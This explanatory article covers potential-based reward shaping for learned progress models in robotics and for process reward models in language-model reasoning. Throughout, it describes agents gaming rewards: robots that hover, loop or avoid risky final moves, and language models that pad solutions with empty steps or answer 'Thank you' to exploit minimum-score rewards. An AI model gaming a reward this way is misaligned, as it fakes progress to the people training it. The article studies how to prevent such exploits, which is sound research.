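# Learned progress rewards without a policy-invariance guarantee: how their errors become misbehaviour and what makes them safer

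## What a progress reward is and what the shaping guarantee says

A progress reward is a training signal that rewards an agent for how far it seems to have got with a task, not only for finishing it. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards for them and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. Engineers can write a progress reward by hand, as a formula over measured distances and angles. In recent robotics, a learned model often computes it from camera images, and any mistake in that model then affects what the agent learns to do.

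Suppose a robot arm must stack three blocks under a fixed camera. The *state* is the whole physical situation, including the positions and motion of the arm and blocks and how firmly the gripper is holding. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the robot's software, here mainly the camera image. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action, and training changes that rule. An *episode* is one attempt, from loose blocks on the table to a finished tower or a timeout.

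Every step of an episode brings a reward, often zero. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, with later ones multiplied by powers of a *discount factor* γ below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return, while the same reward on the thirtieth step adds less than 0.05, so discounting favours policies that finish early. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return, and more than one policy can be optimal.

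For stacking, the natural *task reward* is 1 when the tower stands and 0 otherwise. A *progress model* is a learned model that scores how far the task has advanced, usually from images and a written instruction such as "stack the three blocks". It might output 0.2 when the gripper reaches the first block and 0.5 when the block is in the air. A *progress reward* is any reward computed from those scores.

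### Why designers do not simply reward completion

The task reward is enough in principle, but a robot with an untrained policy almost never builds a tower by accident. Until it does, every attempt has a return of zero, so the training algorithm treats a near miss the same as a minute of flailing.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) shows this in simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, with episodes of 280 or 500 steps. Each training run was repeated five times. Runs that happened to reach the goal converged quickly to the optimal policy, but many never reached it, and their returns stayed at zero throughout training. After a first success, the algorithm still has to determine which of several hundred movements contributed to it.

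Longer tasks make both problems worse. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a completion signal cannot distinguish an action that moves the task forward from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work. A progress reward can tell them apart if its scores are right. In a simulator, an engineer can build a progress reward from exact positions, such as the distance from gripper to handle. A robot in a real kitchen rarely has those numbers, which is a large part of why a model that works from pictures is appealing.

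### The bicycle that rode in circles

Rewarding progress can go wrong even when progress is measured perfectly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

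*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a numerical version of the bicycle example. The bicycle is on a short track where each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns +100, with no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction, a forward move earns +2 and a backward move still earns −1. Each trip forward and back then earns +1, so an agent that shuttles for long enough collects more than it could by reaching the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 for every move in the wrong direction, the round trip earns −2, the same as with no bonus or deduction.

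The agent learned correctly. It found the best policy for the reward it had, but that policy did not reach the goal. When the exploited reward comes from a learned model, this is usually called *reward hacking*, which means gaining a high learned reward without achieving the intended task.

### The shaping theorem

Klassen's repair is a special case of a general result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing what counts as optimal behaviour. Assign to each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, add to the task reward

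F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The set of optimal policies then stays the same for any environment and any function Φ. An added reward with this property is called *policy-invariant*, and adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*.

The proof is short, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give it in a compact form. Write out the discounted sum of the shaping rewards over three steps:

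[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Both cancel. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) survives, and for an episode of T steps the remainder is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero because γ is below 1. If episodes end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which has the same effect. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant, so it doesn't change which policies are best.

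To see the cancellation in numbers, suppose the robot has one block left to place. The potential is 0.2 when the gripper is at the block, 0.5 when the block is lifted, 0.8 when the block is held over the tower, and 0 once the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, we can compare an attempt that places the block with one that lifts it, drops it and then runs out of time.

| Step | Block placed: potential | F | Discounted F | Block dropped: potential | F | Discounted F |
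|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 → 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.250 | 0.2 → 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.250 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.8 | +0.22 | +0.198 | 0.5 → 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.288 |
| 3 | 0.8 → 0 | −0.80 | −0.648 | 0.2 → 0 | −0.20 | −0.162 |
| Sum | | | −0.200 | | | −0.200 |

Both attempts receive −0.2 in shaping, which is −Φ(s₀). The successful one also receives the task reward on its third step, worth 0.81 after discounting, for a total of 0.61. The gap between the two attempts is 0.81, as it would be without shaping. The last step of the successful attempt looks odd because the agent receives −0.8 in shaping for finishing the task. Müller and Kudenko keep their potential below 0.9, under the goal reward of 1, so that the net reward for stepping into the goal is still positive.

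The cancellation means that a policy cannot raise its total by going round in a loop. Individual steps around the loop can still earn positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so the summary people sometimes give of the theorem, "going round in a loop earns nothing", is not quite right. In the table, lifting the block earns 0.25 and putting it back loses 0.288.

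Klassen's slides show that shaping shifts the value of every policy, not only the optimal ones, by −Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. The proof doesn't require Φ to be a good measure of progress, so the guarantee holds even for a learned Φ that scores a toppled tower above a standing one.

A bad potential still slows the robot's training. Bahrpeyma recounts a 2003 result by Wiewiora on the simplest kind of learner, which keeps a table of estimated values. With potential-based shaping, such a learner behaves like an unshaped learner whose initial estimates have Φ added to them, as long as it picks actions in one of the standard ways. The potential is in effect a first guess about which states are promising. A good guess reduces exploration, but the learner has to unlearn a poor one. The equivalence does not automatically carry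 over to neural networks, but it helps to think of shaping as changing the learner's initial estimates while the task reward still determines which policy is optimal.

### In what sense the potential form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, spells it out in an appendix. If F is *not* of the potential form, then for some transition rules and some task reward, no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal for the original one. This does not mean that F fails in the environment at hand. For example, Klassen's bonus of 3 would do no harm on a track with a ratchet that blocks every backward move.

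Jenner and colleagues show that partial knowledge of the environment, such as knowing that blocks do not jump across the table on their own, gives a designer less extra freedom in choosing added rewards than one might expect. They fix a list of transitions that may be possible and ask which added rewards are safe in *every* environment consistent with that list, for every task reward. Again, only rewards of the potential form are safe, provided that whenever two different next states can follow the same state, the list allows different actions to lead to them, so that the agent could in some environment choose between the two.

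*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes reward changes that are harmless when the transition probabilities are known exactly. Suppose a push leaves the tower standing half of the time. A designer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for the other by the same amount. This need not be potential shaping, but it changes no optimal policy in that environment because the average reward for pushing stays the same. With other odds, the same change would alter that average and might change which policies are optimal.

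A progress reward without the potential form may still work, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover it, so the case for using it has to rest on facts about the particular robot, task and environment.

### How today's progress models learn to score

The theorem takes Φ as given. In robotics, someone has to produce Φ or whatever other score the reward uses. People rarely grade millions of video frames by hand, so most training methods are designed to work around the lack of hand-graded frames.

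The easiest way to label progress is by time, because later frames in a video of a successful attempt are usually closer to completion. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives frame t of a successful video of T frames the target score t/T. In an eight-frame video, the second frame gets 0.25 and the last gets 1. This needs no manual labelling and works for any collection of good demonstrations. However, it assumes that progress is proportional to time, so a robot that pauses for two seconds to line up a block is scored as progressing throughout the pause. It also provides no obvious labels for failed attempts.

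Comparing two frames avoids absolute scores. Some models look at the scene before and after an action and output a signed change; Zhang and colleagues cite a system called VLAC that works this way. Others ask only which of two images is closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko put that question to a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, and then fit a scoring function r to the answers. Under the standard formula the probability that image i beats image j is

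e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j)),

so training pushes up the scores of images that win their comparisons. The answers can be rough. Against true distances in the simulator, the small models that they used picked correctly in 75% of comparisons for opening a microwave and in 48% for opening a drawer, where always naming the first image would have scored 49.5%. In the four table-top tasks one model favoured whichever image came second at least 80% of the time.

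Comparisons can also cover whole attempts. This is the main addition by Liang and colleagues, who trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It is hard to say whether frame 40 of a failed attempt deserves 0.3 or 0.5, but the attempt as a whole was clearly worse than a success at the same task. Their model learns from t/T targets within good videos and from better-or-worse judgements between videos, so it can use failures that methods based on frame order alone have to discard. It was a third better, in relative terms, than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poor ones.

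Finally, one can use an existing vision-language model without further training. TOPReward, described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, prompts the model with the question of whether the task is complete and uses the probability it assigns to the word "true" as the score. Older variants measure how well an image matches the written goal. Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a rough prior about meaning rather than a calibrated measure of progress, and say that the scores often need rescaling or thresholds before they can serve as a reward. Other groups fine-tune the vision-language model on graded attempts, which again requires labels.

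All of these methods face the problem that progress depends on what has already happened, which a single image may not show. This has little to do with the quality of the network. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick up and place several objects. The first and second picks can look almost the same, though they belong to different points in the task. Many models therefore take in a clip of recent video, which helps only while the clip still includes the relevant event.

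### Two gaps between the theorem and practice

Müller and Kudenko's comparison shows the theorem's practical value most directly. They learned a score from a small vision-language model's image comparisons. In one arm, they turned the score into a potential Φ and added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward. In the other, they added a learned score of the same kind directly to the task reward. The direct version helped about as much as the potential on two of the five tasks in the main comparison, opening a window and opening a microwave, but hindered learning a good policy on the other three. One of those three was turning on a stove burner, where the vision-language model had answered 70% of comparisons correctly, so the problem was not limited to tasks with near-random labels.

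The potential version improved on the task reward alone in all five. In a separate test on a door-opening task, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with an artificial labeller whose error rate they could set. The robot learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. These results fit what the theorem predicts, though each method had only five runs (twenty with the artificial labeller) and the potential changed during training, which complicates the proof.

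Many progress rewards in use do not have this form. It is simpler to reward the robot at each step with the score itself or the gain in score, and the gain is an especially easy choice when the model outputs changes in score rather than levels. The guarantee then no longer applies, and errors in the score can change which policy is best instead of only slowing the search for it.

The other gap remains even when the potential form is exact, because shaping preserves the optimal policies of the task reward even if that reward is wrong. In the experiments above, the simulator's state showed for certain whether the door was open. A robot with only a camera lacks that information, so training needs a *success test* to decide when the task is complete, and this test is increasingly a learned model too. Liang and colleagues train their model to output a success judgement for each frame alongside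 the progress score, using the final frame of a demonstration as the example of success. Such a model can produce a *false positive*, a high score for behaviour that does not deserve it. If the success test wrongly fires on the third step of the attempt in which the robot dropped its block, it adds a discounted 0.81 to that attempt's −0.2. The return is then 0.61, the same as for the attempt that built the tower.

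## Turning a progress estimate into a reward

A progress model produces scores, and the designer must choose how to turn them into rewards. The common options differ by at most a line of code, but they can make different behaviour optimal even when every score is correct. It therefore helps to compare them first assuming a perfect progress model.

Suppose the stacking robot has one block left to place. Its progress is 0 at the start, 0.5 with the block in the gripper, 0.9 with the block over the tower, and 1 once the block is in place, which ends the episode. Each move takes one step, there is no time limit, and γ = 0.95. The robot could finish, hover (hold the block over the tower forever), or loop (repeatedly lower the block to the 0.5 position and raise it again, forever). The table gives the return for each behaviour under six rewards, where p is the progress before a step and p′ the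 progress after it.

| Reward for one step | Finish | Hover at 0.9 | Loop between 0.5 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score itself: p′ | 2.26 | 17.60 | 13.90 |
| Plain change: p′ − p | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Positive changes only: p′ − p if above 0, otherwise 0 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 4.40 |
| New maxima only: the amount by which p′ beats the episode's best score so far | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Pairwise comparison score (formula below) | 2.16 | 1.26 | 4.18 |
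| Discounted change plus task reward: γp′ − p, plus 1 for completion | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the potential-based form from the shaping theorem, with progress as the potential, set to 0 once the episode ends. Under three of the other five rewards, the one of the three behaviours that earns the most reward never finishes the tower.

### Paying the score itself

The simplest option is to reward the robot with its current score at every step. Finishing then returns 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.95² × 1, or about 2.26. Hovering brings the same first two rewards and then 0.9 at every later step, for a discounted total of about 17.6. Because finishing ends the episode and stops the rewards, the robot gets the highest return by never letting go of the block. A time limit barely helps. Even with a limit of four steps, one more than finishing takes, hovering returns 2.94.

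One fix is to continue the episode after success, so that a robot with a finished tower keeps collecting 1 per step. Finishing then returns 19.4, more than hovering. Another fix is to subtract 1 from every score. Each step then gives a negative reward until the tower is finished, so finishing returns −0.60 and hovering returns −2.40. But ending the episode early in any other way also stops the negative rewards. If knocking the block off the table ends the episode, a robot that rarely succeeds may get its highest return by doing so immediately.

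### Paying for gains

Rewarding the change in progress removes the steady reward for hovering. Finishing returns 0.97 and hovering 0.88, so finishing ranks higher, as it should, but the gap is small and disappears once the last move is risky.

Suppose the robot is at 0.9 and places the block successfully with probability q, while a failure topples everything and permanently loses all progress. Success pays 0.1 and failure costs 0.9, so an attempt is worth

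0.1q − 0.9(1 − q) = q − 0.9.

Hovering earns 0 from this point on, so the robot should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. But someone who has use only for a finished tower would want it to try at any chance above zero. Adding a task reward of 1 to the plain change in progress lowers the threshold to 45%. If the robot can start again after a failure, it can earn back most of what it lost, and the threshold falls to about 39% even without a task reward.

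A designer might try to correct this risk avoidance by rewarding positive changes and ignoring negative ones. That recreates the problem of the bicycle that rode in circles. Each time the robot lifts the block, the progress estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the robot earns 0.4. Lowering the block carries no penalty, so repeating the loop gives a return of about 4.4.

Rewarding only new maxima closes that loop, because the second trip to 0.9 doesn't exceed the previous best. A failed attempt also loses no reward, so the robot always tries. And the undiscounted total can never exceed 1 in an episode, which is a useful limit when some scores may be wrong. One drawback is that the reward now depends on the best score so far, which the current camera image doesn't show, so the policy needs that number as an extra input to predict its own rewards. Another is that the robot earns nothing for picking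 the block up again after a drop. A single false score of 0.95 early in the episode would also cancel the reward for nearly all of the real progress that follows.

Rewarding new maxima can also favour a dead end. For example, a quick grip might get the block over the tower in two steps but be unable to release it, while a careful grip takes four extra steps and then finishes the task. The quick grip's return is 0.88 and the careful grip's is 0.97 × 0.95⁴, or 0.79, so a robot maximising return would choose the grip that never completes the task. Rewarding the plain change in progress has the same fault. Adding a task reward of 1 gives the careful grip the higher return in this case, but the quick grip would have the higher return again if the delay were long enough.

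*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for reward code that a language model writes for small grid puzzles. A one-time bonus for a milestone prevents repeated collection but can still change which behaviour earns the most reward, while a bonus at every step can favour long episodes. Such rewards often work anyway. On a puzzle in which the agent must find a key and open a door, it succeeded 2.3% of the time with the completion reward alone and 97.6% of the time with code that the language model had revised after short test runs. On an easier puzzle, crossing a gap in a strip of lava, the agent succeeded 64.4% of the time without the language model's code and 38.2% of the time with its first draft. Results on the lava puzzle varied widely between runs, both with and without the code.

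### Paying a pairwise comparison

When a progress model outputs signed changes and the robot receives them directly as reward, it can collect reward by repeating any loop of states around which the outputs sum to more than zero.

The most detailed example comes from Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*. They trained a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of robot and human video, in which people had marked the key moments of each task. The model sees the start, the goal, and a "before" and an "after" view, and outputs what they call a hop. A forward hop is the gain as a share of the progress still to be made, and a backward hop is the loss as a share of the progress already made:

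forward: (p′ − p) / (1 − p)  backward: (p′ − p) / p

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 progress covers 0.4 of the remaining 0.5, so the hop is +0.8. Going back loses 0.4 of 0.9, so the hop is −0.44. The round trip adds up to +0.36, although the robot ends where it began. When the hop is used directly as the reward, with discounting, looping returns 4.18 and finishing returns 2.16. Under this formula, a loop between two levels has a positive sum whenever the levels add up to more than 1, so such a loop must reach the second half of the task.

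Tan and colleagues convert each hop back into a progress level before using it in the reward. For example, a hop of +0.8 from 0.5 moves the estimate up by 0.8 of the remaining distance, to 0.9, and a hop of −0.44 from there brings it back to 0.5. They prove that the reconstructed level always stays between 0 and 1, which adding up predicted raw gains would not guarantee.

A learned model can reward loops even if its formula scores every move and its reverse as exact opposites. For example, it could output +0.2 from pose A to B, +0.1 from B to C and −0.2 from C back to A, for a net gain of 0.1 per loop. Computing one score per observation and using the differences between scores as rewards is safer, because those differences sum to zero around any loop before discounting.

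### Why the plain change rewards time at high progress

The plain change lacks only a factor γ compared with the potential form. Tan and colleagues work out what that factor does. Over three steps, the return from plain changes is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

In the potential form, the two appearances of each intermediate score cancel. Here Φ(s₁) appears with weight 1 and again with weight −γ, so (1 − γ)Φ(s₁) is left over. In the same way γ(1 − γ)Φ(s₂) is left over from the second state. For an episode of T steps the return is

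G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_T₋₁)] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T).

If the episode never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving a constant plus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all the scores. Maximising the plain change is then the same as maximising a reward equal to the score at every step, so the robot benefits from every moment it spends at high progress. The table shows this for hovering, whose value under the second reward, 0.88, is 0.05 times its value under the first, 17.60.

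In a task that ends on success, a robot rewarded with the plain change still earns more by finishing than by hovering, provided finishing is certain. Tan and colleagues' conclusion that this reward encourages a robot to reach a good state and stagnate there is therefore too strong for such tasks. Their formula for finite episodes keeps the last term, which equals what the robot would earn by staying at its final score forever. In the example, that term supplies 0.90 of the 0.97 for finishing. The problem arises when an attempt can fail, as in the earlier risk calculation. If failure brings a permanent loss and there is no task reward, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt equals the score for hovering. A progress model that gives 0.98 to a block held just above its place sets that threshold at 98%.

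Including the missing γ changes this because it penalizes hovering. In the potential form, each step at 0.9 gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.9, or −0.045, and hovering forever gives a discounted total of −0.9. A failed attempt also totals −0.9. Since failing is no worse than hovering, any chance of the task reward makes the attempt worthwhile.

### What happened on robots

Tan and colleagues tested the potential form on eight real tasks, including fitting a square block over four pegs, capping a pen and zipping a bag. They adapted the progress model to each task with one human demonstration, then added the discounted change in its score to a completion reward, which is given when the same score passes a threshold. The trained policies succeeded in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for policies trained on the completion reward alone. In ten simulated tasks the final success rates were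 almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the shaped runs needed 395 episodes instead of 560 to get most of the way to those rates. The simulated result looks roughly like what the theorem would suggest, since shaping affected the speed of learning more than the final success rate.

Tan and colleagues tested the choice of form in an ablation, removing one component at a time and retraining. On three of the real tasks, the full method averaged 85.0% success. Without the policy-invariant form, the average was 41.3%, a larger loss than from removing any other component. They report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stop there, as one would expect where the last move often fails. However, the result is a single average over three tasks, with no spread between runs. They also do not specify whether the weaker version kept the completion reward, which alone lowers the threshold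 for a risky attempt from 90% to 45% in the worked example.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is an apparent counterexample. The researchers trained robots on unfamiliar tasks with a video-reasoning model as the only source of reward. They tried potential-based shaping but found it "sufficient" to use the score itself, clipped and rescaled, as the reward. According to the first row of the table, their robots should have stayed just short of success.

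The explanation is probably when the episodes end. Each real-robot episode lasts 20 steps, and evaluation episodes in simulation also run for a fixed number of steps. The robot receives no success signal during training, so presumably episodes don't end early when it completes the task. With 20 steps, the discount of 0.9 that Schroeder and colleagues use on the real robot, and the progress values from the stacking example, finishing and staying finished returns 8.2, while hovering returns 7.5. If success ended the episode, finishing would return only 2.1.

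Potential-based shaping also has little effect in their setup. The theorem preserves the optimal policies of the task reward, and here there is no separate task reward. Shaping a reward that is zero everywhere gives every policy the same return, apart from any potential the designer leaves in place at the final step. After 20 steps at γ = 0.9, that remainder is worth only 0.12 times the final score. So the result does not show that the raw score is as good as potential-based shaping in general, but it does suggest using the raw score as the reward and keeping the episode length fixed when a robot has no success test. In a long episode of this kind, however, a robot at a score of 0.9 still needs about a 90% chance of success to justify risking all its progress.

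The potential form has continued to do well where a task reward is available. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds the discounted change in a learned score to the environment's completion reward and sets the potential to zero at terminal states. Across 40 simulated tasks, average success was 18 percentage points higher than with the completion reward alone after the same amount of training. On three real insertion tasks, success reached 60.0% after 30 minutes of training, compared with 23.3% without shaping. Because the baseline is a sparse reward rather than another kind of progress reward, these results support using a progress model more than they support the potential form in particular. The direct evidence for that form is Tan and colleagues' ablation and Müller and Kudenko's comparison in simulation.

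Nie and colleagues also point out that the potential form does not correct the model's errors at individual steps. If a cup slips from the gripper and the model scores the fall as progress, the action that caused the drop receives a positive shaping reward. Later steps cancel this reward in the total, but the error still slows learning, as any bad potential does.

### Reasoning steps and the problem of length

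The same question arises in a simpler setting when language models solve mathematics problems step by step. A *process reward model* reads a partial solution and scores its latest step, usually for correctness. The direct way to use it in training is to treat each score as the reward for that step and add up the rewards, typically without discounting. If most scores are positive, adding steps usually increases the total.

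*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) documented the consequence in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The researchers rewarded it for correct final answers and added the process scores. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote a long list of tiny steps. The first were empty headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The return was 146.42, whereas a correct answer was worth only 5 in their training runs. Accuracy on MATH, a standard test set, fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. With the reward for correct answers alone, it rose to 30.6%.

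They proposed two remedies. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from each score r and removes anything that is still positive:

reward for step k = min(rₖ − η, 0).

Good steps then earn nothing and poor ones cost something, so padding cannot raise the total. This resembles subtracting 1 from every progress score. The second remedy, *Delta*, pays the difference between a step's score and the next one's. For a solution of K steps,

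reward for step k = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ if k < K − 1,
reward for step K − 1 = rₖ with k = K − 1,
reward for step K = 0.

For a four-step solution whose first three steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, Delta gives rewards of 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. These sum to 0.9 from the first step onwards, 0.7 from the second and 0.8 from the third. Each step therefore receives credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, whereas a progress change subtracts the previous score from the current one. Delta is not policy-invariant, because a step still gains from an undeserved high score. But that gain is at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer, and writing more steps does not increase it.

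| Reward in training | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus raw process scores (after one pass) | 11.2% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but the process scores then added little. Across six models, combining Clip and Delta changed MATH accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with rewarding correct answers alone, and lowered it in one. These results are for models that always picked their most probable next word. With random sampling, the gains were somewhat larger. Gao and colleagues also tested two familiar fixes for length, a constant penalty per step and division by the number of steps. With either fix, solutions artificially padded with some kinds of repetition could still score higher than the originals.

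Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, changed the way the scores combine. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, the sum is 1.9 and the minimum −0.5. Ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 10.9 and leave the minimum where it was. The steps up to and including the worst one all receive −0.5 as their return, since they led to the error, and the steps after it receive 0. In practice the researchers approximate this by multiplying each score by a weight,

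exp(−rₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

with T = 0.1, so that nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. This suits scores for correctness. It would not work on a robot's progress levels, whose minimum is usually the 0 at the start.

With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after 25 updates. It had learned to write plans, which scored well, and to avoid the calculations, where it made mistakes. With the minimum score and no answer checking, the same model averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 39.5% before training and close to the 48.3% from answer checking alone. These scores are for the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect a failure later in the run. Around update 270, the learned reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in every run that relied on process scores alone.

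By then the model had learned to exploit the minimum step score. Adding steps can never raise the minimum, but leaving steps out can, and the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rates a harmless remark as an acceptable beginning. In an earlier variant, a poorly chosen baseline (the average that training subtracts from each reward) had penalised solutions with more steps, and the model put its whole solution into one very long step.

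Checking the final answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy on five benchmarks to 53.3%. Most of that rise came from one small benchmark, where accuracy went from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four changed by less than one point. The gain in stability is the more convincing result, but it depends on how the two rewards are weighted. When the researchers doubled the process rewards in a run with a related model, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted these solutions, the process reward model had not been trained on examples of such repetition, and the run collapsed within five updates. Giving detected repetitions no reward did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

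## What the guarantee leaves open when the potential and the success test are learned

The shaping theorem still holds when the potential contains errors, because the shaping terms cancel for any bounded sequence of values. Suppose the arm has not moved, but a progress model scores the first four frames of an episode at 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7. With γ = 0.95, the hallucinated 0.9 adds 0.95 × 0.9 to the reward on the first step, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −0.1 whatever the robot does, so no policy gains from the hallucinations.

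The guarantee holds only if the code computes each score once and uses that same number when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. The code must also discount the potential with the learner's own γ and set the potential to zero when the episode ends.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the theorem to a language model that scores text descriptions of the state. They conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies. This is true of the formula, but their algorithm breaks one of the theorem's conditions. A planner gives the agent a list of subgoals, such as "pick up the key" and "unlock the door", and the potential is the score for the active subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, the algorithm scores the resulting state against the old subgoal as the agent arrives and against the new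 one as it leaves. If holding the key scores 1 for the old subgoal and 0 for the new one, the agent gains 1 on arrival and nothing is subtracted when it leaves. If the agent drops the key and the planner reissues the subgoal, the agent may be able to collect the reward again.

Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation, because the theorem would then apply to the state and subgoal together. Hounwanou and colleagues turned off shaping in their training run to save computing time, so their experiment doesn't show whether the error matters in practice.

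A mismatch in γ is also easy to introduce. Suppose the learner uses 0.95 but the shaping code uses 0.99. The penalty for hovering at a score of 0.9 is then 0.009 per step instead of 0.045, for a discounted total of 0.18 if the robot hovers forever. The penalty for a failed attempt is still 0.9. With a task reward of 1, the robot should now try the last move only if its chance of success is above 72%, whereas with matching discounts any chance of success would be enough. When a policy commits to several movements at once, as Nie and colleagues' simulated robot does with five, the shaping must also discount over the same interval as the learner.

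### Random noise

A model that always scores a toppled tower at 0.8 is wrong, but its error cancels because the score is consistent. Other models score the same image differently each time, for example because they sample their answers at random. If the code queries such a model again when the agent leaves a state, it may subtract 0.85 where it had added 0.92, leaving 0.07 uncancelled.

If the arrival and departure readings have the same average, these leftovers average to zero, so no policy gains from them in expectation, but they do make the returns noisier. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shaping total over a 20-step episode has a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is large next to a task reward of 1. Storing the arrival score and reusing it at departure removes all of this noise except that from the first reading.

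The averages may differ if the model treats "before" and "after" images differently. Suppose it scores any image 0.02 higher when the image comes second. Every step then adds 0.02 to the reward, which totals 0.38 over a very long episode and rewards the robot for prolonging it. Such a bias is plausible, since one of Müller and Kudenko's labelling models strongly favoured the second image. Their method avoids this problem by fitting one score per image before it computes any reward.

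### The end of the episode

Bahrpeyma recounts a 2017 result by Grześ that a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can change the policy a shaped learner converges to. A good progress model scores a finished tower near 1, so the code has to set the learned potential to zero at the end of the episode.

Programmers can easily remember to set the final score to zero after a success but forget to do so after a timeout. Take the stacking robot with γ = 0.95, a limit of 20 steps and a starting score of 0. If the robot hovers at 0.9 until time runs out and the last state keeps its score, it gets 0.95²⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.32, of shaping reward. Placing the block on the third step is worth 0.90. If a failed attempt loses all progress for good, hovering is better whenever the attempt succeeds less than about 36% of the time. If the score is set to zero at the timeout, hovering earns nothing, so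 the robot should always try.

This leftover still matters late in a long episode, because discounting starts from the robot's current step. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, it is worth only 0.006 at the start, but on the last step a robot at a potential of 0.9 would need an 89% chance of success to justify trying.

Engineers sometimes stop an attempt at a time limit only for convenience, even though the task hasn't ended. The learner then adds its own estimate of what the robot would have earned afterwards. Under shaping, that estimate already includes a deduction for the last state's potential, so that state should keep its actual potential. Setting the potential to zero would penalise the robot for being close to the goal when the attempt stopped.

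Müller and Kudenko set terminal potentials to zero, as do Nie and colleagues. Tan and colleagues prove invariance by letting the episode run forever, and their proof gives no rule for the final potential of an episode that ends.

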